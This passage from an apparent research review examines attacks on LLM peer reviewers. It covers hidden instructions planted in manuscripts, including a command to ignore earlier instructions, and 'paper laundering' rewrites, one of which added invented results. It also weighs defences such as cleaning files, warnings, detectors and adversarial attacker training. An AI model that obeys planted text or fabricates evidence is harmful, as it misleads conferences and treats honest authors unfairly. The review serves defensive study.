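The English instruction moved 52.5% of all the papers from acceptance to strong rejection. Theocharopoulos and colleagues suspect that the Arabic instruction failed because developers train models to follow instructions mainly in English. Even so, the Arabic text changed the verdict on 37% of the papers, for the better almost as often as for the worse. The model ran at temperature 0, so random word choice can't explain these changes. Apparently an added line could change the verdict even when the model did not obey it. Some of the changes attributed to obedience in the other experiments might therefore have followed from any extra text.

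No author would ask for a rejection, so these figures measure how much hidden text can control one small model, not how often a real attack would succeed.

In *Susceptibility of large language models to hidden nudge injection*, Tomazini, Bianchini and colleagues (2026) tested whether hidden instructions could reverse a chatbot's verdict on a manuscript in either direction. In July and August 2025 they gave four chatbots 180 manuscripts on cardiology and critical care, half of them preprints and half published articles. They recorded each verdict, hid a request for the opposite verdict in the manuscript and asked again. The chatbots reversed 608 of 720 verdicts, or 84.4%. DeepSeek-V3 reversed 100% of its verdicts, Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.8%, GPT-4 82.8% and Claude Opus 4 57.2%.

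Most of those reversals were from acceptance to rejection, because the chatbots had initially accepted 643 of the 720. In the other 77 cases, the chatbot had rejected the manuscript and the hidden text asked for acceptance, which is closer to what a dishonest author would try. The hidden text worked in 58 of them (75%). The team asked for each verdict only once per condition, so a few of those 58 might have changed on a second reading even without the hidden text.

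The team then repeated the test, this time telling the chatbots to disregard any recommendation inside the manuscript and to report it. They conclude that this made no meaningful difference, since the chatbots still reversed 76.8% of verdicts. But their detailed results show that hidden requests for acceptance, the kind of attack an author would use, became clearly less effective, with successes falling from 58 of the 77 cases to 31. For Claude Opus 4, they fell from 15 of 32 to 3 of 32.

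A chatbot may follow hidden instructions even when it notices them. After the warning, DeepSeek-V3 pointed out the hidden text in 61.1% of the manuscripts and changed its verdict in 99.4%. Claude Opus 4 pointed it out in 98.8% and changed its verdict in 38.9%. Reviewers who copy only the recommendation would miss any mention of the attack elsewhere in the answer.

### Twelve models on the same papers

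*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 models on 898 papers from NeurIPS 2022, ICLR 2023 and ICLR 2025. Most models rated the unaltered papers higher than the human reviewers did, particularly the weaker papers. Llama 3.3 70B's ratings were 1.50 to 2.43 points higher, depending on the conference. Most models also reported more confidence than the humans did.

GPT-5.4 was slightly harsher than the human reviewers on both sets of ICLR papers, by 0.45 and 0.54 points, and GPT-5.4 mini was harsher at all three conferences. So the generosity that Keuper found is common among LLM judges but not universal.

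Li and colleagues used an altered font to hide a command at the top of each paper, telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and give only a positive review. For each model, they counted how many of the papers rated below 8 out of 10 without the command reached 8 with it. They treat 8 as good enough for acceptance. The table gives results for nine of the models.

| Model (release) | NeurIPS 2022: below 8 before attack | Of those, raised to 8 or more | ICLR 2025: below 8 before attack | Of those, raised to 8 or more |
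|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini (July 2024) | 28.0% | 94.1% | 59.7% | 25.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini (April 2025) | 60.7% | 52.8% | 37.9% | 12.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (June 2025) | 46.7% | 68.6% | 14.3% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5 mini (August 2025) | 79.3% | 8.0% | 91.3% | 7.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (October 2025) | 99.7% | 0.0% | 80.5% | 3.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (December 2025) | 44.3% | 65.4% | 13.3% | 62.6% |
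| Qwen3.5 9B (March 2026) | 29.3% | 68.2% | 9.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 97.3% | 0.3% | 96.0% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (May 2026) | 48.3% | 63.3% | 13.8% | 63.4% |

Interpreting the success rates requires knowing the ratings before the attack. Gemini 3 Flash already rated 86.7% of the ICLR 2025 papers at least 8, so raising 62.6% of the rest brings the total to about 95%. ICLR had accepted about three quarters of the papers in this sample, which explains some of the high ratings. GPT-5.4 rated nearly every paper below 8, so far more of its ratings could have risen to that level, but only 7% to 13% of its lower ratings rose at all and almost no paper reached 8.

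GPT-5.4's written reviews seem less secure than its scores. In about a third of cases, the review of the attacked paper contained fewer negative remarks. But Li and colleagues did not test harmless hidden text for comparison, so the attack may not have caused all of that change.

Newer models were not always more resistant to hidden instructions. OpenAI's models improved sharply between GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 mini, but Google's three models, released over eleven months, were almost equally easy to manipulate.

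### Why the results disagree

Some hidden instructions fail. In a study published in December 2025, Bonifazi, Buratti and colleagues, in *Are Large Language Models Better Peer-Reviewers Than Humans?*, hid several sentences encouraging strong acceptance on every page of 400 ICLR and NeurIPS papers, half of them accepted and half rejected. Average ratings out of 10 changed little:

| Model | ICLR, clean | ICLR, hidden text | NeurIPS, clean | NeurIPS, hidden text |
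|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 5.54 | 5.86 | 5.51 | 5.83 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 4.37 | 4.82 | 4.72 | 5.12 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4.48 | 4.49 | 4.89 | 4.79 |

The changes for Gemini 2.0 Flash were not statistically significant. GPT-4o mini gave one paper the lowest possible score, 1, and its review showed that it had detected the hidden text and penalised the paper for it.

Gemini 2.0 Flash's score rose from 2.50 to a perfect 5.00 in the tests by Choi and colleagues but did not change here, so the age of the models can't explain why these results differ from the medical study's. A likely reason is that the hidden text never reached the model. Bonifazi and colleagues supplied PDFs and do not report checking whether Gemini could read the white text, and Keuper found that Gemini's web service could not. Tomazini and colleagues used Word files, and Gemini 2.5 Flash reversed nearly every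 verdict. But Collu and colleagues did get hidden text through to Gemini 2.5 Flash in PDFs, so the format does not reliably block it. *SafeReview* (2026) reports that hidden prompts raised the ratings of a related model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, by 4.26 points.

GPT-4o mini evidently could read the hidden text, so failed delivery doesn't explain its small gains. The reviewer's request may have helped limit them, since Bonifazi and colleagues told the models to act as rigorous reviewers, keep to the conference's acceptance rate and reject unsound papers outright. But asking for strictness did not stop GPT-4o mini from raising its scores in the medical study, so the wording of the hidden text and the choice of papers probably mattered too. In Li and colleagues' tests, the same command worked on 91.9% of GPT-4o mini's lower-rated papers from ICLR 2023 but only 25.8% of those from ICLR 2025,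 with the same rating scale.

Whether GPT-5 mini follows a hidden instruction could depend heavily on the wording. It followed the instruction completely in Keuper's test but mostly did not in Li and colleagues'. Part of the gap comes from the threshold, since Keuper counted a 6 as favourable and Li and colleagues required an 8. But in Li and colleagues' test, only 10% to 20% of GPT-5 mini's lower ratings rose at all. Li and colleagues used a notorious command that developers have good reason to train against, while Keuper's text did not mention earlier instructions and could pass for the reviewer's own opinion of the paper.

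Li and colleagues also varied the attack on Gemini 3 Flash and found that the wording mattered most, while repeating the command brought no consistent gain. Placing the command at the end of the paper worked best, whereas in the experiments behind the Author-Reviewer-Organizer framework the beginning was more effective. An author can't rely on a general rule about position, but can test several versions. GPT-5.4 resisted one well-known phrase very well, but that result doesn't show how it would fare against an author who kept trying new ones.

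Reported attack results also depend on how much room the ratings have to rise. If two models both obey a hidden instruction to give a high rating, the attack can appear to fail on the one that already rates generously and to succeed completely on the one that rates harshly. A useful test would report ratings with and without the hidden instruction, include harmless hidden text as a control, and confirm that the model received the instruction.

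### What the tests say about current models

Developers have since released stronger successors to nearly all the models in these experiments. Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4o mini and the Gemini 1.5 and 2.0 models were already old when the studies that used them appeared. The newest models tested, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, date from March and May 2026. The only Anthropic and Google models in the benchmark by Li and colleagues were small, fast ones, so it provides little evidence about those companies' strongest systems.

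Recent papers can rest on evidence from older models. *Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, October 2026) reported that automated reviewers remain vulnerable to manipulation, but the team's own reviewing system runs on Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model. Newer models may be much harder to fool, as GPT-5.4 was, or their resistance may vary by developer, as it did among their predecessors.

In 2026, NeurIPS used hidden instructions to make chatbots insert telltale phrases, and The Transmitter reports that this was effective in catching reviewers who misused AI. At least some chatbots in use that year therefore still followed hidden text, though this does not show how often authors' hidden requests for praise succeed.

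The model that reads a paper may not be the strongest one available. Tomazini and colleagues chose free or cheap chatbots because individual reviewers are most likely to use those. A conference that runs its own LLM judge can choose a resistant model and control how the software reads each file, but it can do neither when a reviewer secretly uploads the paper to a free chatbot.

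## Raising scores by rewriting, without breaking a rule

Even if a conference removed every hidden instruction from its submissions, authors could still influence an LLM judge through the visible text. The judge has to respond to that text, or it would give every paper the same score, but the same sentences contain both evidence and persuasion.

An email assistant is easier to protect than an LLM judge. A malicious message might persuade the assistant to forward private files, but the surrounding software can still block all forwarding until the user approves it. The judge outputs only an opinion, such as a score of 8 out of 10. Software can't simply block that score, because some papers deserve an 8, and the number doesn't show whether the research or the wording produced it.

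The effect of wording is easiest to see where the right answer is known. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) added persuasive language to incorrect solutions to maths problems, and all 14 LLM judges tested were susceptible, often giving the wrong solutions inflated scores. A research paper has no answer key, and much of its persuasive writing is legitimate. Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, give the example of the section that compares a paper with earlier research, which can describe the paper's novelty fairly or exaggerate it. A filter that looks only at the wording can't distinguish the two, because that requires knowing the research.

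### Paper laundering

Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, a position paper at ICML, argue that today's AI systems should not write reviews. They set two conditions for automating any part of reviewing:

- Diversity: the system must not collapse the range of expert opinion that peer review brings together.
- Resistance to gaming: authors must not be able to raise their scores easily without improving the science.

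Baumann and colleagues conclude that current systems meet neither condition. Even a system that met both would need further justification, because the community would have to decide who is responsible for its mistakes and how much human oversight to give up.

They tested resistance to gaming with paper laundering, in which an LLM rewrites a paper to raise its score from LLM judges without changing the science. An LLM judge reviewed each of 60 randomly chosen ICLR 2026 papers. Using the paper's source file and the review, another model then rewrote the whole paper to earn a higher score, and the judge reviewed the new version. Nobody corrected the rewrites, which cost about $0.25 each.

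The team tried four sets of instructions, two rewriting models (GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4) and three judges (the same two models and Claude Sonnet 4.5). Across the 24 combinations, scores rose by an average of 0.45 points out of 10, and every judge raised more scores than it lowered. The GPT judges tended to give larger increases than Claude. Both rewriting models were GPT models, so this may reflect the known tendency of LLMs to favour their own writing.

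Baumann and colleagues say that laundering need not violate any current conference policy, because authors may openly use AI to improve their writing. That is true of the method, but some of what it produced would break the rules. The team inspected five papers whose scores had risen by at least a point. The rewriting had added a section of invented accuracy figures to one, and a new theorem that the original paper did not prove to another. An author who submitted the invented figures would be presenting fabricated results, perhaps without having read them. Some of the 0.45-point gain may therefore come from fake evidence, but the experiment does not show how much.

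Yang and colleagues tried to separate presentation from evidence. Their system could rewrite sections such as the abstract, introduction and discussion, and could rephrase the methods, but it could not touch the data, tables, figures, equations or proofs. It worked in rounds. In each round it read three LLM reviews, chose edits that responded to them, collected new reviews and kept the new version only if the reviews had improved. After up to eight rounds, scores rose by an average of 1.21 points across three judges, and 75.1% of papers gained at least one point. On a smaller set of papers, the team compared this system with simpler methods:

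| Method | Gain with Claude Sonnet 4 | Gain with Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One rewrite of the whole paper (laundering) | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Repeated rewriting of the abstract | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| Repeated rewriting of the whole paper with a fixed set of edits | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Repeated rewriting with edits chosen from the reviews | 1.53 | 1.02 |

The 0.45-point gain is therefore closer to what a careless author could achieve than to the most a determined one could. Repeated attempts also give an author more chances to score higher by luck, but the judges' scores for an unchanged paper typically varied by less than 0.3 points, too little to explain a gain of more than a point.

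Three people compared 30 pairs of original and rewritten papers without knowing which was which, and by their combined ratings only 20 pairs had kept the same scientific content. The system had barely changed the methods and experiments, but it had often changed the conclusions and main claims, which scored only 0.97 out of 2 for similarity. A good referee should lower the score of a paper that claims more than its evidence supports.

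### Does a clearer paper deserve a higher score?

Conferences ask reviewers to rate clarity, so a rewrite that makes a good idea easier to understand should raise the paper's score somewhat. Baumann and colleagues reply that laundering adds no experiments and aims only at the judge's preferences. But laundering could still make a paper clearer, and nobody asked human experts to compare the laundered papers with the originals.

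The kinds of edits that worked are better evidence of gaming. In tests by Yang and colleagues, rounds that changed the paper's comparison with earlier research produced a new best version 49.3% of the time, compared with 27.8% for rounds that polished individual passages. If clarity explained the gains, polishing should have done better.

One paper in those tests rose from 3 to 6. The judge had criticised it for using only two datasets. The rewrite called the same two datasets "complementary data regimes", and the judge then listed them as a strength, repeating the phrase, and softened its criticism. Clearer writing might justify a higher mark for presentation, but the judge also raised its mark for the paper's contribution, which the rewrite had not changed.

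*Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) changed one feature of the writing at a time. Claude Opus 5 rewrote 504 ICLR 2026 papers in a confident style and in a cautious one, with instructions to preserve the content. All six LLM judges tended to prefer the confident version. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the confident version higher for 40% of papers and the cautious version higher for 6%. Rewriting the papers to resemble native or non-native English made little difference.

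The judges mostly penalized caution rather than rewarding confidence. The cautious versions contained 13.6 hedging expressions per 1,000 words, compared with 1.5 in the originals and 0.8 in the confident versions. All six judges scored the cautious versions below the originals, while only two, GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3, scored the confident versions significantly above them. Wang and colleagues had found the same asymmetry in older models. A heavily hedged claim is arguably a weaker claim, so scoring it lower is not always a mistake.

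These results make the gain in scores from laundering harder to explain. Baumann and colleagues found that their rewriting models added 78% more hedging words than they removed, which, if anything, should have lowered scores. The new framing, extra analysis and invented material are more likely causes of the gain.

Some persuasive edits fail to raise scores. In *Breaking the Illusion of Review Reliability under Static Evaluation*, Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2026) applied six kinds of persuasive edit to the abstracts of 300 ICLR papers, including exaggerated claims and appeals to the effort behind the work. Most of the seven LLM reviewing systems, built on older or smaller models, gave the edited papers lower scores on average. Papers that started with low scores tended to gain, which the team interprets as a hidden weakness. It could also be a statistical effect. If any change of wording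 moves a score unpredictably, papers that started unusually low will tend to rise and those that started unusually high will tend to fall. But authors can exploit even unpredictable changes by trying several versions and submitting the one that scores highest.

### Would human reviewers reward the rewrite too?

Human reviewers also respond to good writing. In *Writing Matters*, Feld, Lines and Ross (2023) asked 30 economists to judge papers by PhD students. Each economist read five papers in their original form and five others after language editing. They rated the edited papers higher and were more likely to accept them for a conference. Human referees would therefore also fail a security standard that required judges to ignore presentation entirely.

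There is less evidence on text that an LLM wrote to get a high score from an LLM. *LLM-REVal* (2025) took the 15 pairs of papers in which LLM judges most strongly preferred an LLM-written paper to a matched human-written one. Thirteen people with graduate training in computer science compared the papers without knowing who had written them. They preferred the human-written paper in 56.7% of judgments and the LLM-written one in 33.3%. The papers in each pair were separate works, not versions of the same one, and picking the most extreme pairs made disagreement more likely. The result suggests that human and LLM preferences differ, but it doesn't show how a referee would rate a paper that an LLM had rewritten to raise its score.

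The more important difference is that authors can practise on an LLM judge. They can't ask next month's referees to score eight drafts, and a trick that works on one referee may irritate another. With LLM judges, much of the gain carries over to other models. When Yang and colleagues gave papers tuned for one model to a different model, the average gain was still 0.88 points, compared with 1.42 when the models matched. Baumann and colleagues argue more generally that human reviewers' mistakes partly cancel out when a conference combines several opinions, whereas models trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes.

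### Is 0.45 points enough to change a decision?

That depends on how many papers lie just below the line. Macharla Vasu and colleagues set an acceptance threshold of 4.5 and counted how often the two styles fell on opposite sides of it:

| Judge | Average score, confident / cautious | Accepted only if confident | Accepted only if cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.6 / 4.2 | 21.0% | 2.8% |
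| GPT-5.5 | 3.6 / 3.5 | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Qwen3 VL | 8.0 / 7.7 | 0.2% | 0.0% |

For Claude Sonnet 4.6, a difference of about 0.4 points changed the outcome for roughly a fifth of the papers, because its scores clustered around the acceptance threshold. Qwen3 VL's average score moved by almost as much but changed almost no outcomes, because it rated nearly every paper far above the threshold. A conference using Qwen3 VL would have to raise the threshold or rank the papers, and small score differences would then affect outcomes.

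The effect on a paper's average score also depends on how many of its reviews were written by LLMs. If an LLM wrote one of four reviews, a gain of 0.45 points in that review raises the average by only 0.11. If LLMs wrote all four, the average rises by the full 0.45. That would rarely get a clearly weak paper accepted, but it could decide many borderline cases at a conference that relied on LLM scores alone.

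### Do similar reviews mean lost diversity?

To test the diversity condition, Baumann and colleagues used a model that turns each review into a list of numbers representing its meaning and style. They compared two lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the lists point in exactly the same direction and lower when they diverge. For a paper with m reviews, similarity within the paper is the average over all pairs:

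IntraSim = 2 / (m(m − 1)) × Σ sim(rᵢ, rⱼ), summed over all pairs i < j

The second measure, InterSim, is the average similarity between reviews of different papers. A high value suggests that the reviewer makes similar remarks about papers regardless of their content.

| Reviews compared | Human or mixed | LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Same paper, 60-paper experiment | 0.811 | 0.882 |
| Different papers, 60-paper experiment | 0.470 | 0.646 (GPT-5.1), 0.553 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
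| Different papers, all ICLR 2026 reviews | 0.467 | 0.486 |

The last row covers the 75,800 reviews that ICLR received, of which a detection program labelled 21% as fully AI-generated. The gap is much smaller there than in the experiment, where both models followed the same instructions and layout. Among reviews of similar length, it shrinks further, to 0.480 against 0.471. Still, the phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while the most common phrases in the real ICLR reviews each appeared in fewer than 1%.

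Laundering also made the papers more alike, raising the average similarity between their abstracts and introductions from 0.497 to 0.529. Some convergence is to be expected when two closely related models rewrite every paper, but the same would happen if many authors used the same few chatbots to score well with the same judge.

Reviews with similar wording can make different criticisms, so *Twice-Told Critiques* (Gusev, 2026) used an LLM to list the problems each review raised and match those that were the same. The overlap between two reviews is the number of shared problems divided by the number in the shorter list. At ICLR, this overlap rose from 12.0% in 2026 to 21.3% in 2027. A third review added an average of 5.46 new problems in 2027, down from 6.12 in 2026.

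Gusev also found that, across those two years, two reviews flagged by an AI-text detector overlapped 4.5 percentage points more than two unflagged reviews of the same paper. Having an LLM restyle human reviews raised their overlap by less than one point, so style explains only part of the gap. Overlap between unflagged reviews also grew, from 10.8% to 14.5%, so LLM use may not explain the whole rise, although LLM use that the detector missed may account for this growth.

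### Less noise or a shared error?

Agreement might instead mean that LLM judges are less erratic than people. Baumann and colleagues measured agreement by correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. The scores of GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a correlation of 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. Human reviewers of the same papers agreed with one another about as little, with a correlation of 0.14.

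If humans and LLMs judged the same quality and differed only in how much random error they made, the correlation between their scores should be roughly √(0.14 × 0.49) = 0.26. GPT-5.1's correlation with the human scores was 0.26, which is consistent with it judging the same quality with less random error than humans. Claude's was 0.12, which suggests that some of what the two models agree on is not what human reviewers value. Both results are uncertain because the sample had only 60 papers.

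Other data are more favourable to LLM judges. *Get detailed AI feedback on your research paper (free!)*, by the makers of the reviewing tool at paperreview.ai, reports that the tool's scores for 147 ICLR 2025 submissions had a correlation of 0.42 with a human reviewer's, while two human reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.41 with each other. The makers had fitted the tool's scoring formula to other papers from the same conference, an advantage an ordinary chatbot lacks.

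So agreement between scores may partly reflect less noise. The loss is clearer for written criticism, because a second review that repeats the first leaves other flaws undiscovered. Organisers avoid this loss when they add LLM reviews to the human ones, as AAAI did, instead of replacing them.

### How far the comparison with decisions favours humans

Baumann and colleagues also compared how well human and AI review scores predicted ICLR's final decisions. They used the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen accepted paper has a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. On 8,015 papers with at least one human and one AI review, the AUC was 0.822 for average human scores and 0.710 for average AI scores.

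This comparison favours the human scores in at least two ways. The area chairs read the reviews before recommending a decision, so the scores helped cause the outcome they were used to predict. The AI-generated reviews also had this advantage, since reviewers had submitted them to ICLR as their own, but an area chair who recognised one may have given it less weight. There were also far fewer AI-generated reviews, and an average of several scores is usually steadier than a single score. Among the 1,850 papers with at least two reviews of each kind, the AUC was 0.798 for human scores and 0.751 for AI scores, a gap less than half the size of the original.

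The makers of the paperreview.ai tool report a similar result, 0.84 for one human score and 0.75 for their tool, and warn that the way conferences reach decisions gives the human score an advantage. Neither comparison can show which scores better reflect the papers' quality. That would take a measure that doesn't depend on the reviews, such as whether the results later held up.

The evidence that LLM judges can be gamed is stronger than the evidence that they are inaccurate. Low agreement with human reviewers is weak evidence of inaccuracy because human reviewers agree so little with each other. The rewriting experiments avoid this problem by comparing each paper's scores before and after rewriting.

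### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people start aiming at it. Scores from an LLM judge can track quality well until authors start practising on the judge, and badly after that.

Suppose a conference has one place left and will give it to whichever of two papers a known LLM judge scores higher. Paper A deserves 6.2 and paper B deserves 5.4, and at first the judge scores both correctly. B's author then rewrites the paper, testing versions on the judge, and gains 1.2 points, about the average gain that Yang and colleagues measured. B now scores 6.6 and gets the place.

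The next year, two similar papers compete, and each author has time for one more improvement. Another experiment would add 0.5 points of merit, while rewriting would add 1.2 points to the score and nothing to the merit. Both authors rewrite, and the scores become 7.4 and 6.6. The papers are back in the right order, but both scores are too high and neither author has run the experiment. An honest author whose paper deserves 6.5 would now lose to B.

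Authors in this example need not be malicious; they may simply be responding sensibly to the conference's incentives. The damage is limited, though, because Yang and colleagues found that scores stopped rising at about 5.0 to 5.5 when a paper's main weakness was missing experiments. The judges they tested still gave some weight to the evidence, so rewriting helped most when a paper's faults were matters of interpretation.

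## Defences, and whether they can amount to security

Authors can mislead an LLM judge by hiding instructions in a paper or by rewriting its visible text, which is known as paper laundering. Nearly all existing defences address hidden instructions. They act on the file before the model reads it, the organisers' instructions to the model, the model's training or the software around the model. Most of them don't stop paper laundering, because a laundered paper contains no instruction to remove, detect or disobey.

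### Cleaning the document

One defence against hidden instructions is to give the model the same text that a human reader sees. Cleaning software can delete characters that are white, tiny or outside the edges of the page. Re-rendering goes further by turning each page into an image and using a text-recognition program to read the words back. This removes white text and instructions hidden with an altered font, because the program reads only the shapes visible on the page.

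Re-rendering can make the judge less accurate, because text recognition sometimes misreads equations. If it drops a minus sign, the judge may mark a correct proof as wrong. Organisers could also keep the extracted text, compare the two versions and flag any passage missing from the visible page. Some flagged passages will be legitimate, such as descriptions of figures written for blind readers, so a person would have to check each one.

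Cleaning can't remove visible content, so an author could print an instruction in pale grey inside a crowded chart, where the software will read it and a hurried referee won't. In *Does AI Reviewer See the Full Picture?*, Zhao, Khan and colleagues (2026) also attacked figures without using words, by changing pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Three small models that can read images then gave the papers higher ratings, with totals rising by 9 to 14 points out of 80. The attack needed access to each model's internal workings, which authors don't have for commercial models, and re-rendering a figure at another resolution might blur the changes away.

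### Warning the model

The simplest defence is a sentence telling the model to treat the paper as material to review and to ignore any instructions in it. In the medical tests by Tomazini and colleagues, a warning of this kind roughly halved the success rate of hidden requests for acceptance. *SafeReview* tested one against a stronger attack, which used a small model trained to write passages that raise a reviewer's scores. Without an attack, the LLM reviewer would have accepted 30.1% of the papers that the conference had rejected. The attack raised this to 48.3%, and the warning lowered it only to 43.6%.

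Warnings may work better when they forbid specific actions. Willison (2026), a software developer, describes a public challenge in which people emailed an AI assistant to try to make it leak a secret. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and its prompt listed things it must never do because of an email, such as revealing passwords or running commands. After 6,000 attempts, nobody had obtained the secret. The model's training probably explains much of this result, but the challenge can't show how much was due to the prompt. Organisers couldn't write an equally clear rule for an LLM reviewer, because its opinion has to change in response to what a paper says.

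### Detecting attacks

A detector checks the paper before the judge reads it. Long papers make this difficult because one planted sentence may sit among 10,000 tokens of ordinary scientific text. Zhao and colleagues compared several detectors on a set split equally between clean papers, papers with known attacks, and papers with attacks withheld from the detectors.

| Detector | Attacks caught | Clean papers wrongly flagged |
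|---|---|---|
| General content-moderation service | 0% | 0% |
| LLM asked to look for manipulation | 100% | 100% |
| Classifier applied to overlapping stretches of text | 0% | 35% |
| Classifier applied to one representation of the whole paper | 0% | 12% |
| Search through short chunks | 92.86% | 0% |

Zhao and colleagues designed the last method, which splits the paper into chunks, each a short passage or a single figure. An embedding model turns each chunk, and each entry in a registry of known attacks, into a list of numbers. For each known attack, the program retrieves the chunks that resemble it most. An LLM then decides whether any of those chunks is an actual attack, because a paper about prompt injection may quote dozens of attacks without containing a real one.

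The team also ran the detector on 17 of the 18 preprints in which Lin had found hidden instructions. The detector caught all 17, and GPT-4o, when asked directly, caught 11. Neither flagged any clean papers, whereas the LLM in the table flagged everything, so the results of asking a model directly may depend heavily on how one asks.

Before using a detector to punish anyone, a conference would need strong evidence that false alarms are rare. If a detector flags none of 300 clean papers, its actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 1%. At that rate, a conference the size of ICML 2026 would accuse nearly 250 innocent teams. A false alarm does less harm if the organisers only delete the flagged passage and send the rest of the paper to the judge.

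The registry is the method's main weakness. It works against authors who copy a phrase from social media, since those phrases are easy to collect. The attacks that Zhao and colleagues held back were new to the detector, but nobody had adjusted them to evade it. An author with a copy of the detector could keep rewording an instruction until the detector missed it.

*SafeReview* had less success with PromptGuard 2, an existing detector. Adding it to the LLM reviewer cut wrongful acceptances to 10.6%, but the system then rejected 88.1% of the papers that the conference had accepted, which *SafeReview* calls severe over-blocking. However, the papers in this comparison contained planted text, and the system gave the lowest possible rating to any paper the detector flagged. In many of these rejections, the detector may therefore have correctly detected an attack inside a good paper.

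### Training attacker and defender together

A detector or a model trained on last year's attacks may fail against this year's. *SafeReview* tries to avoid this by training an attacker and a reviewer in turn. The attacker is a small language model that reads a paper and writes 8 to 12 sentences to insert in it. Its reward is

r = s_adv − s_orig

where s_orig is the reviewer's rating of the clean paper and s_adv is its rating after the insertion. Once the attacker has improved, the researchers show the reviewer the attacked papers and train it to prefer the review it wrote of the clean version over the one it wrote under attack. The attacker then trains against the improved reviewer, and the cycle repeats.

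The researchers trained the reviewer on 500 NeurIPS papers, then tested it on 1,286 ICLR 2024 papers with three different attackers. The table shows the share of rejected papers that the system would have accepted.

| Attacker | No defence | Reviewer trained once | Reviewer trained repeatedly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 48.3% | 40.5% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 56.4% | 46.6% | 45.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 42.6% | 40.6% | 37.0% |

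The wrongful acceptance rate was 30.1% without an attack, so repeated training removed roughly half of the wrongful acceptances that the attack added. Against the two Qwen attackers, most of that improvement came from the first round. After training, the reviewer was no worse on clean papers and wrongly rejected fewer of them. SecAlign, an earlier method that trains a model to prefer answers that ignore injected instructions, left the wrongful acceptance rate at 40.5% against the Qwen3 4B attacker.

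The starting model was DeepReviewer, a reviewing system that had resisted ordinary hidden instructions better than the other four models tested. Those instructions raised the average rating it gave by only 0.31 points. The trained attackers still manipulated it, so a model that ignores copied phrases may be much less safe than it seems.

The attack also worked on commercial models that the attacker had never trained against. On a sample of 300 papers, it raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's average rating from 5.28 to 7.54, Gemini 3 Flash's from 5.24 to 7.41 and GPT-5.4's from 5.56 to 6.17. GPT-5.4 had almost completely resisted the well-known command in the tests by Li and colleagues, but text written by a trained attacker raised the share of rejected papers it would have accepted from 32.7% to 51.6%.

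Organisers can use this kind of training only on a model whose weights they can change, which rules out most commercial models. The training targets planted instructions, and *SafeReview* leaves subtler changes of wording for future work.

### Adversarial training at scale

AI developers can train their own commercial models this way, and with far more computing power. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attacking model that the company trained through self-play, in which GPT-Red and a group of defending models practise against each other on simulated tasks. In each task, GPT-Red controls one part of what the defender reads, such as an email, a section of a file or a banner on a web page. It earns a reward for making the defender fail in a specified way, and the defender earns one for resisting and still finishing its original task. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find stronger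 and more varied attacks.

OpenAI used about as much computing power on GPT-Red as on some of its largest post-training runs, which shape a model's behaviour after it has learned from text. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red for internal use and has trained the GPT-5.6 models with its attacks.

OpenAI had GPT-Red and human testers attack GPT-5.1 in the same set of scenarios, which differed from those in GPT-Red's training. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the humans in 13%. A model that withstands human testing may therefore still be easy to break.

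GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It practised on a simulation, then got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50 too, and cancel another customer's order. An author who rehearses on a private copy of an LLM judge follows much the same procedure.

Training against these attacks made OpenAI's models much more resistant to them. GPT-Red's direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeed 0.05% of the time, and the model scores above 97% on several benchmarks of indirect attacks that cover developer tools and browsing. OpenAI reports no loss of ordinary capability. However, these averages can hide a weakness to a particular kind of attack. An early version of GPT-Red found a class of direct attacks, called "fake chain-of-thought", that succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1.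 OpenAI puts the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol at below 10%, so these attacks could still succeed far more often than 0.05% of the time.

Indirect attacks remained more successful, with average success rates of 3.77% against GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% against GPT-5.6 Terra and 2.94% against GPT-5.6 Luna, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). Older tests had missed this weakness. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a report on an August update, gives both the new version of Sol and one of its predecessors perfect scores against known attacks arriving through connected apps. OpenAI has since dropped that test because recent models all do so well on it.

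OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports another large improvement, both on GPT-Red's attacks and on an outside test by the security company Gray Swan. The test used 1,810 attacks meant to make agents steal or destroy data, compromise systems or spend money. Digital Applied (2026), an agency that went through the system card for Claude Fable 5, gives figures for attacks on coding agents running Anthropic's models. The attacker was adaptive and had 200 attempts per scenario.

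| Test | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red, direct attacks that succeed | GPT-5.6 Sol: 0.05% | GPT-6 Astra: 0.01% |
| GPT-Red, indirect attacks that succeed | GPT-5.6 Sol: 3.77% | GPT-6 Astra: 0.21% |
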